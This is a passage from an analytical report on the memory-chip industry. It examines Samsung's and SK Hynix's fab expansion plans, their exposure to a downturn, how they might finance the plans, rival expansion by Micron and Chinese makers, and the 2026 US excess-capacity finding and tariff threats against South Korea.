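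Weaker demand, as well as new fabs, caused both downturns. In 2018, cloud-computing companies cut their orders after building up stocks of memory. In 2022, people bought fewer computers and phones after the pandemic. Long building times made both downturns worse because the industry could not quickly withdraw capacity it had ordered when demand looked strong. SK Hynix said in October 2022 that it would cut its investment for the following year by more than half. Samsung did not announce a meaningful cut in memory production until April 2023, after prices had been falling for a year and a half.

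The same cuts, including Samsung's decision to put P5 on hold, helped to create the present shortage. Chipmakers build less during a slump, which leaves them with too little capacity when demand recovers.

Another fall of this size from today's prices would be less damaging than the one in 2023. A fall of two-thirds from September's contract price would take a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip to about $16, almost twice its price eleven months earlier. The companies would lose most of their exceptional profits but might not make losses. The greater danger is that they and their suppliers raise costs to match today's prices, or that prices fall further because more capacity comes online than in past cycles.

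### What contracts and phased spending protect

Both companies now have long-term contracts that include advance payments from customers. Samsung's *Expected Amount and Implementation Plan for 2026 Shareholder Returns* (2026) treats advance payments under its memory contracts as similar to deposits and excludes them from the cash available to shareholders. This is cautious, since Samsung still has to deliver the chips.

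How much a contract protects its seller depends on whether it fixes the price. Suppose a company has sold half its output under contract and market prices fall by two-thirds. If the contracts fix both volume and price, its revenue falls by a third. If they fix only the volume and the price follows the market, revenue falls by two-thirds, although the fabs stay busy. Samsung and SK Hynix have each agreed prices and volumes for their 2027 HBM, but neither has published the price terms of its longer contracts for conventional memory.

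The contracts' dates are a second weakness. A contract for 2027 or 2028 is evidence of demand for chips from Y1 and the first part of P5, but not from Y2, which will ship its first wafers in 2030, or from Gwangju. Some customers have asked SK Hynix for terms of more than five years, and contracts of that length would be much better evidence for the later fabs.

The buyers also depend on the same source of demand, so if investors lost confidence in AI, many large customers would want to cut their orders at the same time. Deposits would cover part of the sellers' losses, but a memory maker may not want to enforce a contract against a customer it will need to buy its next generation of HBM.

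Phased spending probably gives the later fabs more protection. SK Hynix's board has approved 54.3 trillion won for Y2 and M17, mostly for buildings. If demand fell before the machines arrived, the company could leave the cleanrooms empty, and its loss on the two projects would be at most slightly more than half of the 98.7 trillion won in net cash it held in September. Companies also delayed machines when prices fell in earlier cycles, but Samsung and SK Hynix now say in advance that they will build early and equip later.

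This policy also shortens the delay that caused past surpluses. A company with an empty cleanroom can start producing in perhaps eight to ten months instead of nearly three years, so it can wait for better information. But its rivals can react just as quickly. If Samsung and SK Hynix both had empty cleanrooms and saw the same rise in prices, they could fill them at the same time and create a surplus within a year or two.

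Phasing does not protect a chipmaker once the machines are running. By then it has spent most of the money and has the same reason as in 2019 or 2023 to keep producing in a falling market.

### Whether the companies can pay

Samsung's plan runs for 15 years. SK Hynix set no end date for its plan, but spreading it over the same period allows a comparison.

| | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Chip plan | 2,100 trillion won | 1,100 trillion won |
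| Average over 15 years | 140 trillion a year | 73 trillion a year |
| Planned investment in 2026 | More than 108 trillion, including research | Somewhat less than 50 trillion |
| Increase needed to reach the average | About 30%, probably more | About 50% |

Samsung's increase is probably more than 30% because its 2026 figure includes research and may include businesses other than chips.

#### At 2026 profits

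Samsung can afford the increase at present. Its policy for 2024 to 2026 is to return half its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, to shareholders. It had paid out 29.3 trillion won by the end of 2025 and expected in August to have another 90 to 110 trillion (about $63 billion to $77 billion) available to return for 2026. If the earlier payments were half of its free cash flow for 2024 and 2025, Samsung expected free cash flow of 180 to 220 trillion won in 2026. Raising investment from 108 to 140 trillion would use less than a fifth of that.

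SK Hynix is in a similar position. Bernstein's estimates of its HBM revenue imply total sales of roughly 100 trillion won in the third quarter. At that rate, its policy of investing around 35% of sales would allow about 140 trillion won a year, almost twice the 73 trillion its investment plan would need in an average year. Its plan to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026 also suggests it has more cash than it can quickly spend on fabs. Together the two companies expect to have 190 to 210 trillion won for shareholders for the year, close to the 213 trillion their investment plans would need in an average year.

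Edaily reported in November that Samsung and SK Hynix's combined cash had passed 329 trillion won (about $250 billion). That would pay for about a year and a half of both plans at the average rate of spending.

#### Through a downturn

The 15-year average is a much harder test because it includes bad years. SK Hynix's sales in 2025, then a record, were about 97 trillion won. If sales returned to that level and stayed there, 35% of them would pay for 34 trillion won of investment a year, and the 1,100 trillion won plan would take 32 years. Sales in 2023 were only about a third of the 2025 level.

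Samsung invested about 53 trillion won in 2023, and that February it had to borrow 20 trillion won (about $16 billion) from its display subsidiary to help fund chip investment. If investment were 50 trillion won, close to the 2023 level, in three of the plan's 15 years, it would have to average about 163 trillion won in the other 12, which is 50% more than the 2026 figure.

Outside money can cover only a small part of the plans. SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion (roughly 40 trillion won) from its US share sale, less than 4% of the cost of its plan. Listing Solidigm, its American flash-memory subsidiary, would have raised more, but SK Hynix put the listing on hold in October, citing market volatility (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). The South Korean government plans to spend 6 trillion won (about $4.5 billion) over four years on the southwestern chip cluster. The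 plans therefore depend on memory profits. Both companies can easily pay for the fabs they are now building, and probably for the next few, but they can complete the full plans on time only if profits stay far above their pre-2026 level.

### Expansion by Micron and Chinese makers

Micron's first new fab in Idaho may open before any of the large Korean ones. In December 2025 the company expected the fab's first wafers in mid-2027, a few months before Y1's. In January 2026 it broke ground near Syracuse, New York, on a $100 billion site for up to four DRAM fabs, though these will take decades to complete. Micron's DRAM revenue was close to SK Hynix's in the second quarter of 2026, so Micron alone can affect the balance of supply.

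China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, is also expanding, as TechRepublic noted. In December 2025 it applied to sell shares in Shanghai to raise 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion), partly for production lines. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker, was planning a third fab in Wuhan. CXMT's share sale is small next to the Korean plans, but Chinese makers have government backing and a large home market where buyers want to depend less on foreign chips. They may keep adding capacity when prices no longer justify it.

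American export controls limit the advanced machines that Chinese companies can buy, which makes it harder for them to compete in HBM. Their expansion would therefore affect ordinary DRAM and NAND first. This makes SK Hynix's M17 more exposed than a fab that can switch between HBM and other DRAM. The expansion would also hurt HBM indirectly, because Korean makers would move more wafers into HBM if ordinary memory became unprofitable.

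The Korean companies have to weigh the risk of building too much against the risk of building too little. A maker that waited while Micron and CXMT expanded could avoid some of the losses in a slump but would lose customers in the next shortage. Each company therefore has a reason to build even if it expects the industry to build too much.

### The US finding on excess capacity

On 25 November 2026 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) found that policies in 14 economies, including South Korea, China, Japan and the European Union, had led to excess manufacturing capacity. USTR (2026) called these policies unreasonable and a burden on American commerce. The finding allows tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which the United States uses against foreign trade practices it considers unfair.

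The report on South Korea accuses the country of "expanding its manufacturing capacity untethered to market conditions", as quoted by Nam, and says this leaves less of the world market to American manufacturers. Its main examples are the car, chip and petrochemical industries. On chips, it cites faster permits and new power and water supplies for the planned southwestern cluster, according to iNews24's *美, 호남 반도체 클러스터 지목* (2026). It also objects to tax breaks and to a target of $200 billion in chip exports by 2030.

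US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer cited support and infrastructure plans that South Korea had announced in the summer as grounds for tariffs over excess production, according to 이 (2026), *美 USTR 대표 “한국 정부 지원·인프라 계획, 과잉생산 관세 근거”*. He told CNBC that such plans increased supply without responding to actual demand.

#### The evidence for excess

According to the report, two Korean companies have more than 70% of the world DRAM market and 51% of NAND sales. It also cites South Korea's trade surplus in goods with the United States, which rose from $28.5 billion in 2021 to $55.2 billion in 2025 (정, 2026, *美, 과잉생산 관세...한국 15% 상한 유지 25% 인상 가능성 열어둬*). The market shares show that the industry is concentrated, but they are not evidence of excess capacity, because both companies' products are now in short supply.

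When it opened the investigation in March, USTR said that structural excess capacity could show up as large or persistent trade surpluses or as unused capacity. South Korea has such surpluses, but its memory industry doesn't have unused capacity, since customers want more chips than the fabs can make. The report's case on petrochemicals is better supported, because Korean plants in that industry are running at only 60% to 70% of capacity.

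Today's shortage does not fully refute the complaint, because the Gwangju fabs will open in the 2030s and policies can create excess capacity then even if memory is scarce in 2026. The government influenced where the companies would build, and its pledge to double capacity is a production target rather than a response to orders. However, the state's 6 trillion won is less than 1% of the 800 trillion planned for the four fabs. Its help with land, power and permits is worth more than that, but the companies will pay for nearly everything on the fab sites and have not promised to build on a fixed date. SK Hynix explicitly ties its spending to market conditions.

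Lincicome (2026), in comments to the investigation, argues that the United States should have to show a causal link between government policy and excess capacity, using long-term evidence for each industry. That standard would be hard to meet for memory chips. The industry had severe surpluses in 2019 and 2023, but prices recovered within about two years each time, which fits an ordinary cycle better than permanent overproduction.

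#### The replies from industry and Seoul

Chip industry officials told Nam that the charge of overproduction made no sense because American technology companies were asking Korean makers for more memory. They suspected that Washington wanted grounds for tariffs or for demanding more investment in the United States. Another official pointed out to iNews24 that the US government also supports chip plants, in Texas and Arizona. This is a fair reply to a complaint about subsidies, but it does not show that either country's support has no side effects.

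South Korea's industry ministry said that companies' own investment plans and market demand drive production, and that it was not considering major changes to its policies (Lee, 2026, *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity*). President Lee gave a different defence, arguing that the time for leaving things to companies alone had passed and that governments now have a larger part to play in helping them compete, including by providing infrastructure for the Gwangju cluster (Yi, 2026, *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme*). His view is common among governments that support chipmaking, including the American one, but it makes the ministry's argument harder to sustain.

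### Tariffs and pressure to build in the United States

The proposed tariff would do little direct harm to the chip plans. It would cap the total rate on most Korean goods at 15%, including the normal tariff and the 12.5% tariff the United States imposed in July over forced labour. The rate on goods already subject to the July tariff would therefore rise by at most 2.5 percentage points (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). USTR could raise the total to 25% if talks fail or South Korea does not keep its commitments. It will take written comments until 5 January 2027 and begin hearings on 25 January.

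Chips covered by Section 232, a separate law on imports that affect national security, are exempt from the new tariff, so the complaint about memory fabs would raise costs mainly for Korean exporters of other goods. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity.

The larger threat to chips is a higher tariff under other legal powers. In early December, after a ground-breaking ceremony for TSMC's expansion in Arizona, President Trump warned that companies without American factories could face rates of up to 300%, depending on the industry. He did not announce such a rate for memory. It would be expensive for American companies, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's DRAM and no other supplier could replace them quickly. The effect would also depend on how the United States treated memory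 inside finished products, since much Korean HBM goes first to TSMC in Taiwan.

The United States may want money from Korean chipmakers as well as factories. In July, a single industry source said it was seeking a share of their profits, according to *US seeks share of Korean chipmakers' 'excess profits'* (Lee, 2026). Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

SK Hynix's one large project under way in the United States is a $4 billion plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, for packaging HBM and testing new designs. The company broke ground in August and aims to begin mass production there in the second half of 2029. Like Samsung's Onyang line, the plant will stack DRAM made elsewhere, so it will need wafers from fabs such as Y1 and Y2. Neither company makes DRAM in the United States, and Samsung's existing and planned fabs in Texas are for processors and other logic chips.

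Solidigm has dropped a much bigger American project, a plan to spend about $45 billion (59.4 trillion won) on two NAND fabs in Marcy, New York. That is more than SK Hynix's board has approved for Y2 and M17 together. Solidigm expected to pay for the fabs partly with revenue from an expanded plant in Dalian, China, but the US government did not grant the export licences needed to ship more American equipment there. American limits on Chinese chipmaking therefore helped stop a project of the kind that the tariff threats are meant to encourage.

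This leaves SK Hynix with less to offer in trade talks. Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of system semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, advises Korean companies to go ahead at home while staying flexible about additional lines in the United States. An industry official told Nam that American pressure was no reason to hold back necessary investment. The companies have enough cash for now to build in both countries. Experienced engineers and advanced machines are harder to find, and a new American memory fab would compete for them with Yongin, Pyeongtaek and eventually Gwangju.

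Trump's term ends in January 2029. Of the fabs discussed here, only Y1, M17's first cleanroom and perhaps the first building of P5 are due to open by then, so a later administration will set the tariffs on chips from most of the new capacity.
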